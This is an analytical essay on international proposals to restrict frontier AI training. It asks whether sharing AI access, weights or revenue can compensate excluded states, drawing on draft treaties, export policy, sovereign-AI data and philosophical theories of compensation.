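# Whether shared access to AI benefits compensates for being denied the right to build

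## What excluded states would give up and what they would be offered

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build it, most of them in the United States and China, and many researchers worry that future systems could help people make biological weapons or could escape human control. Some of these researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit who may build frontier AI. States bound by such a limit would lose something, so most of the proposals promise those states a share of what AI produces, whether as services, money or technology. A state's right to build is its freedom to develop frontier AI itself or to let its companies do so. In the bargain considered here, excluded states give up that right in return for benefits, while builder states keep it.

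A coalition of larger powers might ask a country of about forty million people, with good universities, two or three AI start-ups and a government data centre, to sign a treaty promising never to train a frontier model. Inspectors would check its data centre periodically. In return, its hospitals, schools and firms could use the coalition's models at a reduced price, and its treasury would get a share of the revenue from those models. The country might well end up richer than if it had paid to build a model that turned out second-rate. But foreign governments and companies would decide which frontier models exist, how they behave and who may use them. The question is whether the access and the money can compensate for that loss of control, or at least make it acceptable to ask the country to give it up.

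### Building a model and using one

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights. Running the model, or inference, uses the fixed weights to compute an answer to a request. Both take compute, the chips and data centres that do the arithmetic, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips working together, which makes it hard to hide and comparatively easy to forbid.

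Researchers measure a training run by its number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), and several draft treaties set their limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same figures, a thousand H100s would cost a little over $30 million and pass 10²⁴ in under two weeks. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times as much computation as the limit allows. A limit of 10²⁴ would therefore bind the country of forty million as well as the superpowers, because its government, if determined, could afford to cross it, even if the very best models are out of its reach.

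A state that has not built a model can still use one. Usually the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer can then change the model, raise the price or cut off access. Alternatively, the developer can hand over the weights or publish them, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model on their own machines indefinitely. Much of the disagreement about what excluded states should receive is over whether a treaty would promise API access or the weights themselves.

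### Bans that cover every state

A ban on building AI can apply to all states or only to some, and this changes the moral question. A state with a grievance about a universal ban has to object to the ban itself or to the people who administer it. If the ban is partial, an excluded state can also ask why other states may build AI when it may not.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the simplest universal ban. Every party would prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes, so no party would have a frontier model to share. Article VII, a single sentence on benefits, commits parties to collaborate in good faith so that "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems are distributed globally". It specifies no sum, timetable or procedure, and because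 the distribution is to be global, a state that never signed would have as good a claim as one that did. This would be very weak compensation, but there is less to compensate for because no party keeps a right that another has lost.

That equality might not last. Miotti also proposes that the parties negotiate an international agency, which would research powerful AI and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that someone could build human-level systems safely. The draft leaves open who would then build them. A state that accepted the cap because every other state did could, some years later, be barred from building systems that others were allowed to build.

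The much longer draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would also bar every party, including the United States and China, from training a new model above 10²⁴ FLOP, and parties would have to stop research that makes training markedly more efficient. Exceptions are possible for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

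The agreement would give states unequal power over decisions. An Executive Council would govern it, beginning with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Other states could join the Council if its members let them. Amendments would take effect for all parties once the Council agreed on them, and the other parties could only make recommendations. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and approve it in writing, and either side could refuse. A university in our country of forty million would need the consent of two foreign governments to train a medium-sized language model. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that it reflects where power over AI already lies and that a small council can act quickly. Those are reasons the treaty might work, but a state outside the Council could accept both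 and still feel that it had been given no reason to think the arrangement fair.

That state would mostly receive permission. It could own AI chips and run existing models on them, under monitoring, and it could buy more chips with a presumption of approval, while states outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. Each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, partly because a state might build up a chip industry and then leave. The draft provides no revenue share and does not promise access to anyone else's models. The article on testing adds that parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. Scher and colleagues describe the freedom to make and hold chips as a positive incentive to join, but states have that freedom today, and the coalition would be taking it from those that refuse. Whether its return counts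 as a benefit depends on the baseline used to measure gains and losses.

Even a ban with the same rules for every state would favor those whose companies already have large models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them but could not retrain them on a large scale. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, which reduces this advantage because any party with monitored chips could run those too. The unpublished models would stay with the companies that own them, and most frontier development is in the United States and China.

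Treaties that impose the same ban can differ in who makes the decisions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits as the MIRI agreement and shares much of its wording. Yet it gives each party one vote in a conference that sets overall policy and elects members of a 15-seat council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to states elected on a regional basis, and most council decisions need only a majority. The forty-million country would give up exactly as much under this draft as under the MIRI agreement, but it would have a vote in the conference and occasionally a seat on the council.

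### One builder, or a club of them

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose that a single international institution should do all the world's advanced AI development. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. Signatories would enforce a moratorium on training runs outside the consortium above a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and would restrict chip exports to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Formally, every state gives up its national right to build and gets a role in a shared project.

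The benefits would arrive in two stages. The consortium would begin with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Sharing a cure or a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. General-purpose systems would come later, if researchers could make them safe, and would bring large profits that members would have to divide. Hausenloy and colleagues ask for an equitable division but give no formula.

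The 2023 paper proposes broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the most advanced research, so joining would not guarantee a state a role in that research. Its authors want the consortium to vet findings before sharing them even with researchers from signatory countries. They expect states to join anyway, for the economic benefits and the added safety. This is close to the pure form of the bargain, with an institution in place of the builder states. For the excluded states, much would depend on whether their governments have any influence over that institution, and the paper gives little detail on how it would make decisions.

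*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a plan of the other kind, in which some states go on building. Its title comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations offering to spread the civilian uses of nuclear energy. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group whose members make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share its benefits, especially with members in the Global South, and to keep non-members from developing or possessing high-risk systems. The plan would depend on control over the supply of chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies such as China could join.

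He is also the most explicit about compensation, writing that benefit sharing "compensates states for the costs associated with safety regulation and nonproliferation". Members bear those costs, and they keep a formal right to build as long as they meet the safety standards. Non-members lose that right altogether, and the plan offers them no compensation unless they join. A member that breaks the rules risks being expelled and losing frontier hardware and software.

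The formal right to build may be worth little to a poorer member. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state take its shared chips and weights and then defect, and he wants benefits that empower recipients while guarding against that. The forms he lists include subsidised use of deployed models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, domestic capacity-building, and cash. Most of these would let a country use AI without bringing it much closer to making its own. He asks that recipients take the lead in saying what they would find attractive, and he concedes that nobody yet knows what a just scheme would look like.

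Scher and colleagues describe a related but more adversarial strategy as "race ahead while slowing opponents". They include in this category *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Because the restriction serves one side's aim of keeping its lead, it is harder to present to the other side as a burden shared for everyone's safety.

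### What there is to share, and why anyone would share it

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, have given the fullest classification of the benefits. Their report, for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts as benefit sharing any effort to help people in other countries get at the gains from AI, or get at them sooner, whether those gains are economic or social. They sort what states or companies could share by its place in the chain of production:

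- *Development resources* are the things one needs to make AI systems, such as compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to run the training.
- *Access to systems* covers finished applications, use through an API, and models whose weights the developer has published.
- *Financial proceeds* are a portion of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue that AI-driven growth brings in.

The treaty in our example offers the second and the third but deliberately leaves out development resources, because a state would need them to build and the coalition wants it not to. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the GovAI report, note that sharing resources could help more countries develop their own AI but raises fears about the spread of dangerous technology. They add that money gives recipients the most freedom but may not increase their say in AI development. Their examples of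 practical forms include a pool of compute modelled on CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), lower prices in poorer regions, and a fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays the dividends out internationally.

Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind the calls for sharing. The first is economic growth and development in low- and middle-income countries. The second is technological self-determination, so that these countries can shape the technology instead of depending on foreign systems they have little influence over. The third is geopolitical, since leading states may share to win partners, enlarge the market for their companies, or get other governments to accept safety standards.

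Compensation is not on this list because benefit sharing, as defined, does not require the recipient to have given anything up. A country can receive subsidised AI as development aid or as part of a sales effort. Benefit sharing becomes compensation only when it is linked to a loss. The motives can also conflict within a single transfer. Dennis and colleagues observe that the power to put pressure on a recipient seems a defect to someone who cares about self-determination but an advantage to someone with geopolitical aims. An excluded state would do well to ask which of these motives its partner has.

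The country of forty million should also ask how much of the offer is new. Clare and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly published models hundreds of millions of times, and that API prices for advanced models are falling fast. If the country could buy most of the promised access on the open market next year, the offer is worth only the access it adds beyond that.

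### The nearest real case

Researchers wrote all of these treaty texts, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for an agreement like theirs did not yet exist. But the United States briefly adopted an export regulation that sorted countries in a comparable way. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025, placed countries in tiers that determined how freely American firms could supply them with advanced AI chips. Close allies had the easiest terms, a large middle group faced caps, and rivals such as China faced the tightest controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

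The rule did not forbid any government from training a model, and a country in the middle group could build whatever its supply of chips allowed. But the United States set the caps without the consent of the countries concerned, some of which were friendly. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of tiers and giving better treatment to India, Israel and Poland. It also recommended "using chips as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states". Under that approach, governments would have to bargain for access to compute, and the United States might ask for concessions unrelated to AI safety.

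Sharing AI benefits can discourage countries from building their own AI even without a treaty. In July 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to support access abroad to useful AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute" and to make the United States a more attractive partner. At least formally, a country that accepted this support would keep its right to build and could change its mind later. CNAS was more explicit about limits for richer partners. It favoured building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the American lead in compute.

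## What a state loses when it may not build

A country that gives up the right to build AI loses several things, and compensation for one may not make up for the others. Some losses matter only because of their effects, such as less money or weaker defences, and anything that restored the money or the defences would be enough. Other losses may matter even if the country is no worse off in any other way, and those are harder to compensate for.

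### Income, security and the behaviour of models

Income is the easiest loss to see. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warns that profits may gather in the states that control frontier AI. Firms elsewhere would have to accept the seller's terms, and their workers would compete with foreign-owned automation. A ban on building would cause only part of this, because much of the gain from AI goes to people who use it well, and a bank or hospital in the country of forty million can use a foreign model. Under the ban, the country would lose the developers' profits, the taxes on those profits, and the jobs of the engineers who would have trained the models. Cash could replace the profits, taxes and salaries, though people also value difficult and interesting work for its own sake.

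A government also wants AI for intelligence, cyber defence and military planning. A foreign supplier that can cut off access can also withhold its best systems or copy the data that passes through them. Even published weights come with conditions. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the licence for Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta, prohibits most military uses. They say a state without a frontier model must choose between dependency and weakness, because adopting foreign systems exposes it to their owners and holding back means falling behind. A good enough model of its own would let it avoid that choice. As with income, though, the model matters here as a means to an end, so a country that was just as safe without one would have lost nothing in security.

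A state that may not build also loses some of its influence over how models behave. Developers choose which texts a model learns from and which answers the training rewards, and those choices affect every application built on the model. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that many governments worry about models that reflect foreign values and often do worse in local languages. A country can partly fix the language problem without a right to build by fine-tuning published weights, which means training them a little further on its own texts. This usually needs far less computation than the draft treaties' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. It is harder to change what a model refuses to discuss, or how it describes a disputed border, when the weights are stored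 on a foreign company's machines. Even if the company's answers were good, a people might want to settle such questions for itself as a matter of self-determination.

People also learn by building AI systems. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems. These abilities support one another. Officials will probably judge a foreign model better if some of their colleagues have trained a model themselves, and a country that stops training models may gradually lose the people who can assess the ones it buys.

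### Bargaining power

A state can lose from a ban even if it would never have built anything. Suppose a year's use of a foreign frontier model is worth 100 units to the country of forty million. A model of its own would be worse, worth 60 units after the costs of building and running it. Those 60 units are the country's outside option, meaning what it can get if it refuses the deal.

If the supplier charges 30, buying leaves the country with 100 − 30 = 70. That is more than the 60 it would get by building, so it buys. At a price of 50, buying would leave it with only 50, so it would build instead. The most it will pay is therefore 100 − 60 = 40. The supplier knows this and charges no more than 40, so the country buys access and doesn't build a national model.

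Then a treaty forbids the country to build. If it has no other source, refusing the service leaves it with nothing, so the supplier can charge up to 100. At a price of 100, the country's gain falls from 60 to zero, although it uses the same foreign model as before.

Few suppliers could extract the whole amount. If the two sides always split the gain from a deal equally, and the service costs the supplier nothing to provide, the ban raises the price from 20 to 50, so the country loses 30. If several suppliers compete for the country's business, the price will stay near their costs and the ban may change it very little. Published weights have a similar effect, because a country that could get 70 from a free model would refuse any price above 30, whether or not it had the right to build.

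The right to build is therefore worth most to a buyer when competition is weak and good published models are scarce. Abecassis and colleagues expect good published models to become scarce. They estimate that open models lag closed ones by anywhere from three months to more than six, and they think security agencies in the leading states will press developers to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous. The bargain itself could weaken competition by reducing the number of states whose companies may compete.

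A state may have to give a supplier something other than money in exchange for access to AI. Meinhardt and colleagues note that governments short of capital may trade their data for access, citing Iceland's partnership with the American company OpenAI as an example. A supplier's government could also ask for a vote at the United Nations or a change in trade policy.

Losing bargaining power matters only because of its results, and a treaty could in principle make up for it by capping the price at 40. But nobody can observe that figure once the ban is in force, because it depends on how good the country's own model would have been. That changes every year, and each side would have a reason to exaggerate in its own favour.

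### States that could not build anyway

All this assumes that the country has a realistic prospect of building. One objection is that most states have none, so a ban takes away a right they could never have used. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* describes this limit as the "N-2 problem," meaning that only two of the world's N states can pursue full technological independence in AI.

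The costs support the objection. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive single training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the cost of the leading chip cluster will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. They extrapolated these figures from past growth rates and warn readers to treat them with caution. The 2028 cluster alone would cost the country of forty million about $500 per inhabitant. Leading companies may take on several such projects a year, so a country that paid for only one would not stay at the frontier for long.

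The draft treaties would forbid much more than the best models. In December 2025 a South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom announced A.X K1, a language model trained from scratch with government backing. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed projects, the training took about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. The model was trained on about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and uses 33 billion of its weights to process each one. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per active weight per token, gives about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit in the drafts. The treaties would therefore prohibit training that South Korea has already done, even though A.X K1 is well behind the frontier.

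States can also build together. Abecassis and colleagues propose a joint project for what they call AI bridge powers, countries with serious research and computing capacity but not enough to keep up alone. They argue that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so ten partners can each pay a tenth. The cost of running the model rises with the number of users, so each country might as well pay its own. The project would focus on general-purpose models, leave applications to members' own companies, and guarantee members access to what it produced.

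The memo's evidence that this could work is uneven. It counts five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If they open on time, they will have over six times the capacity that the memo attributes to the whole G7 without the United States in October 2025, which was about 79,000 H100 equivalents. But the same chart shows the United States with more than a million H100 equivalents, and the roughly €20 billion of European commitments would buy about one leading cluster at 2028 prices. The memo also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for California long ago, and it is uncertain how many would return. The plan also needs American chips, as the memo's notes acknowledge, so the United States could obstruct it without any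 treaty.

Even so, the proposal weakens the objection. Ten countries that could not build alone might be able to build together. A ban on all ten would then destroy something valuable, even though each country, considered separately, seems to lose nothing. Countries outside the project would lose as well. A small state with no prospect of training a model still benefits when South Korea, France or India are allowed to, because it has more sellers to choose from.

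A permanent ban would also remove what economists call option value, here the value of being free to build later. Suppose that building today would lose money, but there is a one in five chance that cheaper methods will make a national model worth 60 within ten years. A government that is free to wait will build only if that happens. Ignoring interest, its right to wait is worth a fifth of 60, or 12.

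The value of keeping the option to build depends on how the technology develops. The cost of building a leading model has been rising steeply, which makes the option worth less, though Abecassis and colleagues point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral have come fairly close to the frontier while spending less than its leaders. A country also needs to maintain the skills to use the option. If a treaty lifted its ban after ten years, the country's engineers might have emigrated or changed profession. The memo uses option value to argue for spending on a joint project immediately, since the infrastructure would be useful even if AI progress stalled.

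The objection holds for a very poor country with few engineers, no likely partners and several competing suppliers. The right to build would add almost nothing to its income, security or bargaining power, at least for the next decade. The objection fails for countries like South Korea or France, and the country of forty million is somewhere in between. Paying every excluded state for the same loss would therefore overpay some and underpay others.

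### What a state saves

A state that does not build keeps the money it would have spent. Some advisers think most governments should choose not to build even if they are allowed to. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* tells leaders to "resist the urge to own every model and data centre", to secure access to frontier systems, and to develop domestic strengths where they matter most.

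These savings are easy to count twice. In the example above, the country's own model yields 60 after costs. If that 60 is a value of 90 minus a cost of 30, the loss of 60 under a ban already includes the 30 saved. A country that was never going to build a model saves nothing from the ban.

Two kinds of saving are additional benefits of a ban. First, governments sometimes build for prestige, and a project that cost 50 and produced a model worth 30 would leave the country 20 worse off. A ban would prevent that loss, but a builder state that took credit for it would be claiming to know the country's interests better than the country's own government did. Second, rival neighbours may each pay for a mediocre model chiefly because the other has one. A treaty would let each save that money without falling behind the other, but only if it stopped both at once, and it would not narrow the gap between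 either neighbour and the builder states.

### How much independence building has bought

Governments have been trying for several years to reduce their dependence, under the name of sovereign AI. The CNAS index covers projects outside the United States and China that have public funding and an explicit link to national strategy. The first edition, in April 2026, listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Pablo Chavez, one of its authors, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. By June it listed 184, which CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) places in 67 countries. Forty per cent of those countries have only one project. Ten countries account for about 90 per cent of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds. The investment figures include both money already spent and plans that governments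 have only announced.

CNAS found that more than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner and that an American company takes part in four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 per cent since April, but these may still run on imported chips. CNAS concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's exposure "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

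Meinhardt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after examining what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI offer governments under the label of sovereignty. They found that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on these companies. Countries do benefit, because records stay inside their borders, local staff can run the data centre, and some developers get access to advanced chips for the first time. But a government that has built everything on Nvidia's hardware would have to rewrite a great deal of software to switch to another supplier's, and OpenAI's partners can adapt its models but cannot inspect or retrain them. OpenAI has also shelved Stargate UK, a data-centre project that was part of Britain's plans for sovereign AI.

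Countries come closest to independence when they train their own models. About 40 per cent of the model projects do this, and CNAS says governments choose this route because they fear losing access to foreign models. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare likewise describes many such efforts as a hedge against changes in US rules. According to CNAS, all these models lag far behind the frontier, but some are good enough for their intended use. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and its version translates confidential documents better than one of Meta's Llama models.

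The right to build has not made any of these countries independent, so a ban would take away less independence than the word "sovereign" suggests. Nearly three-fifths of the projects involve infrastructure, and most of the models with a disclosed origin are fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. A cap on large training runs would leave most of that work lawful, though perhaps under inspection. But it would restrict the more ambitious home-trained models, which are the part of the effort that governments value as insurance against their suppliers.

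### Contributor or recipient

Suppose the builder states compensated the country of forty million so well that it was as rich, safe and well served as if it had kept the right to build. Its scientists and companies would still be using a technology they were forbidden to help make. Whether this is a further loss depends on one's view of justice.

The philosopher Paul Gomberg developed an idea he calls contributive justice in a 2007 book on race and opportunity. In a passage quoted in Goodin's review, *How To Make Opportunity Equal*, Gomberg writes that philosophers "have thought that justice is about what people get", whereas he thinks it is about what they are able to do. People need a chance to develop complex abilities, use them for others and earn respect for it. If a few people hold all the complex jobs, higher pay does not give the rest that chance, so Gomberg proposes that everyone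 share both the complex work and the routine work. *Contributive justice and meaningful work* adds that what we do shapes the people we become at least as much as what we get.

In *What Liberals Get Wrong About Work*, Sandel (2020) discusses American workers who lost out from globalisation. Liberals offered them a larger share of the gains from growth, but he argues that many of them cared even more about producing things that others need and winning esteem for it. The bargain over AI resembles that offer, except that the states providing the compensation would also be the ones that had stopped the recipients from producing. In *Markets, merit and the dignity of labour*, the economist Robert Sugden (2022) criticises part of Sandel's case. He calls Sandel's alternative to the market, an economy that somehow matches rewards to people's true merits, "deeply incoherent". An excluded state can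 accept that criticism, because its complaint is about permission to contribute and does not depend on any theory of what contributions should earn.

These arguments concern people and their careers, so applying them to states takes a further step. Mormina (2018) supplies it in *Science, Technology and Innovation as Social Goods for Development*, arguing that justice requires a fair distribution of the capability to produce scientific knowledge as well as of the knowledge itself, and that this capability belongs to societies. A lone scientist cannot produce much without universities, firms, funders and colleagues. Much of what such a community knows is also tacit, learned through practice and never written down. On this view, a country that receives a model, even with its weights, does not thereby gain the ability to make the next one.

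International law gives the claim some support. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Timmermann (2013), in *Sharing in or benefiting from scientific advancement?*, finds two rights in this phrase, one to take part in science and one to enjoy its results, and notes that the Chinese delegate Peng-chun Chang asked for both during the drafting. The binding covenant of 1966 explicitly mentions only the benefits, and most legal scholars have followed it. Timmermann thinks they have neglected the right to take part, and he describes excluding willing researchers as a failure to recognise them as peers.

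Gomberg asks for the chance to develop complex abilities, which a country can do in medicine, physics or AI safety, so his argument does not give every country a right to train frontier models. As long as frontier AI is one field among many, exclusion from it is a limited loss of standing. The loss would grow if AI systems came to do most of the important work in the other fields too. Goodin also doubts that any society would give up the tangible benefits of distributive justice for something as intangible as esteem, and a poor country might reasonably prefer the money. That preference would show that the loss can be outweighed, though the country could still regret it. Giving the country's researchers places in the project that builds the models might repair the loss, but more services would not, because the country would only be receiving more.

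## What counts as compensation for a loss

To compensate a country fully for a loss is to leave it as well off, in its own judgment, as it would have been without the loss. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Theories of compensation* (1989), borrows the US Supreme Court's phrase for this, "a full and perfect equivalent". Without such a standard, a builder state could describe almost any benefit as compensation, including software it would have sold to the country anyway. Goodin also separates compensation from restitution, which means giving back the thing itself. If builder states restored the right to build, that would be restitution, and it would end the bargain of offering shared benefits in place of that right.

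Courts usually measure a loss against the position someone was in before the injury. That works well enough for a broken leg, but it works badly for a technology that changes every few months. Suppose the country of forty million had no model on the day it signed but would have had one worth 60 units five years later. A payment that kept the country in its position at signing would cover none of that loss. Compensation should instead be measured against the future the country would have had if it had not signed.

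### Gifts, bribes and unpaid gains

Compensation has to be linked to a loss, so a gift does not count. If a rich state sends a country free medical software and later bars that country from building AI, it cannot count the software as compensation.

A bribe buys a decision, so its size depends on what the people deciding will accept, and they may not be the people who bear the loss. If the coalition paid for a president's re-election campaign in return for a signature, the country's engineers would be no better off. Even an honest payment to the treasury can resemble a bribe when a government short of cash gives up a right that only its successors would have used.

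Compensation also has to reach the loser. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a reform as an improvement if its winners could compensate its losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and harmed landowners. The test doesn't require the winners to pay. If a ban on building made the rest of the world safer by an amount worth 500 and cost the country 60, it would pass with 440 to spare, even if the country received nothing. As Goodin points out, winners who could pay and do not are making a choice about distribution. A builder state may be right that the world gains from having fewer dangerous models, but that gain doesn't compensate the country for its loss of 60.

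Compensation does not require an admission of guilt. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, distinguishes compensation that expresses regret and apology from compensation that only restores a loss. Builder states would presumably offer the second kind, since they think the ban is justified. An excluded state that regards the ban as an insult might then receive the money but not the apology it wants.

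### The same ends or different ones

Goodin distinguishes two ways of making someone as well off as before a loss. In the essay, which he reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, he gives the example of a person who has gone blind and receives a sighted assistant to read and take dictation. Goodin calls this means-replacing compensation because the assistant lets the person pursue the same ends by other means. In his other example, a bereaved person receives a Mediterranean cruise. The cruise does not replace the person who died. At best, it gives the mourner enough pleasure of another kind to be as satisfied overall as before, and Goodin calls this ends-displacing compensation.

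Many economists would see no moral difference. They would say that if someone rates two situations equally, it should not matter which one they get, so the payer may as well choose the cheaper. Goodin replies that this approach protects people from losing out to one another but ignores what happens within a single life. A policy that forces a person to drop one project and take up another redistributes among that person's own goals, and he thinks this needs as much justification as redistribution between people.

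Goodin gives two reasons. The first is that people generally want their lives to be coherent over time, and being pushed from one project to another makes that harder. The second is autonomy. Goodin imagines that someone sells his house without asking him, at a price so good that he would have agreed. He would still have a complaint, because respecting people means respecting the choices they actually make. He doesn't object when artists choose to sell unique paintings, so his argument applies most strongly to a ban that a state has not accepted.

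Goodin also finds support in how governments compensate injured people. A late-1970s Oxford study examined eighteen kinds of financial support for the ill and injured in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for pain or lost faculties, while most covered lost earnings and extra costs. Goodin takes this as a sign that we prefer to replace like with like, but it could equally be a sign that pain is hard to price. His example of the vicar is more persuasive. Thieves took a Constable painting worth £100,000, which the church had insured for only £2,000. The vicar explained that the church had never meant to sell the painting and could never replace it, so full insurance had seemed pointless.

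The distinction separates uses of AI that might otherwise look alike. Suppose the country's hospitals wanted a national model to read scans and help find new drugs. If a foreign model is as good and as reliable for those purposes, the hospitals have lost nothing they cared about. Suppose also that the army wanted a model it could use to detect cyberattacks without anyone's permission. A foreign model might detect more attacks than the national one would have, but its supplier could withdraw it in a crisis, so it does not replace the means of independent defence. Better hospitals would be like the cruise, a real benefit of another kind. A copy of the weights on the army's own machines would come closer to replacing what the army lost, though the country could not train a successor when its attackers' models improved.

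Whether a loss can be compensated depends heavily on how the country's goal is described. If the army's purpose is safety, a reliable ally might provide it instead, but no foreign promise can provide safety without reliance on an ally. Full compensation is judged by the recipient's own standards, so the country gets to say what its goal is. That gives it a reason to describe every goal so narrowly that only a national model would satisfy it. Its past conduct offers some check on this. A country that has relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for decades cannot easily claim that it finds all dependence in defence intolerable.

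Money can be either kind of compensation, depending on what it can buy. Goodin says cash makes good the loss of an ordinary car because the owner can buy another. Cash could likewise replace the tax revenue the country would have collected from its AI companies. But the ban stops the country from acquiring its own frontier model at any price, so it would have to spend the money on something else.

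Goodin concludes that where a loss is irreplaceable, preventing it is better than paying for it. This is a reason to make the bargain's ban as narrow as safety allows before arguing about money. He accepts that a policy might still be right even if it causes irreplaceable losses. When a British government commission was looking for a site for a third London airport, it asked residents what price would just compensate them for moving away, and 8 per cent said that no price would. Goodin thinks it might still have been right to build the airport, and that the displaced residents should certainly have received money. But the government could not have told them that the money left them with no grounds for complaint. In a country of forty million, 8 per cent is more than three million people, so a government that accepted the bargain might be accepting it on behalf of many people who felt that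 no price would compensate them.

*The Irreplaceability of Place* discusses small island states that may lose their land to climate change. It argues that a homeland has historical, personal and sacred value, that neither of Goodin's kinds of compensation can make up for losing it, and that ends-displacing payments sometimes add to the harm. Most countries have no comparable history of training frontier models, so losing the right to build them is much less severe. But the article also criticises existing proposals because they compensate only for individual or territorial rights. Compensation for AI restrictions could make a similar mistake if it paid displaced engineers but left out whatever the country had lost collectively.

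### What a payment adds

Even a benefit of the right kind may count only partly as compensation, or not at all. One test is whether it goes beyond what the market would have delivered anyway. In the earlier example, the ban raised the price of a foreign model worth 100 from 20 to 50. If the treaty promises the model at 20, it adds a benefit of 30, not the 80 the coalition might claim, because under the ban the country could still have bought the model at 50 and gained 50. The added 30 exactly offsets the country's lost bargaining power, so none of it compensates for the other losses.

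If competition had kept the price at 20 despite the ban, the treaty's offer would fail the test completely, however useful the model was. A firm promise would still have some value as insurance. If there were a one in ten chance that the market would stop serving the country, and access were worth 80, the guarantee would be worth about 8.

Benefits that companies have no commercial reason to supply count more easily as compensation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom the market serves badly. It also suggests offering membership and access to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The paper notes that companies may refuse deep access to their models for fear of imitation, which could rule out some socially valuable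 uses. Access that allowed those uses would add to what a country already had, though its value would depend on whether the country wanted them.

The other test is whether the payer already owed the benefit for another reason. Suppose the country's public biobank had licensed medical records to an AI company for a royalty of 5 units a year. If the treaty listed those 5 units among the benefits of joining, the builder state would be using one payment to settle two debts. Alm (2008), in *Contractualism, Reciprocity, Compensation*, treats the duty to return benefits as separate from the duty to compensate for harms. The royalty returns the benefit of the records, so it doesn't also compensate the country for the harm of the ban.

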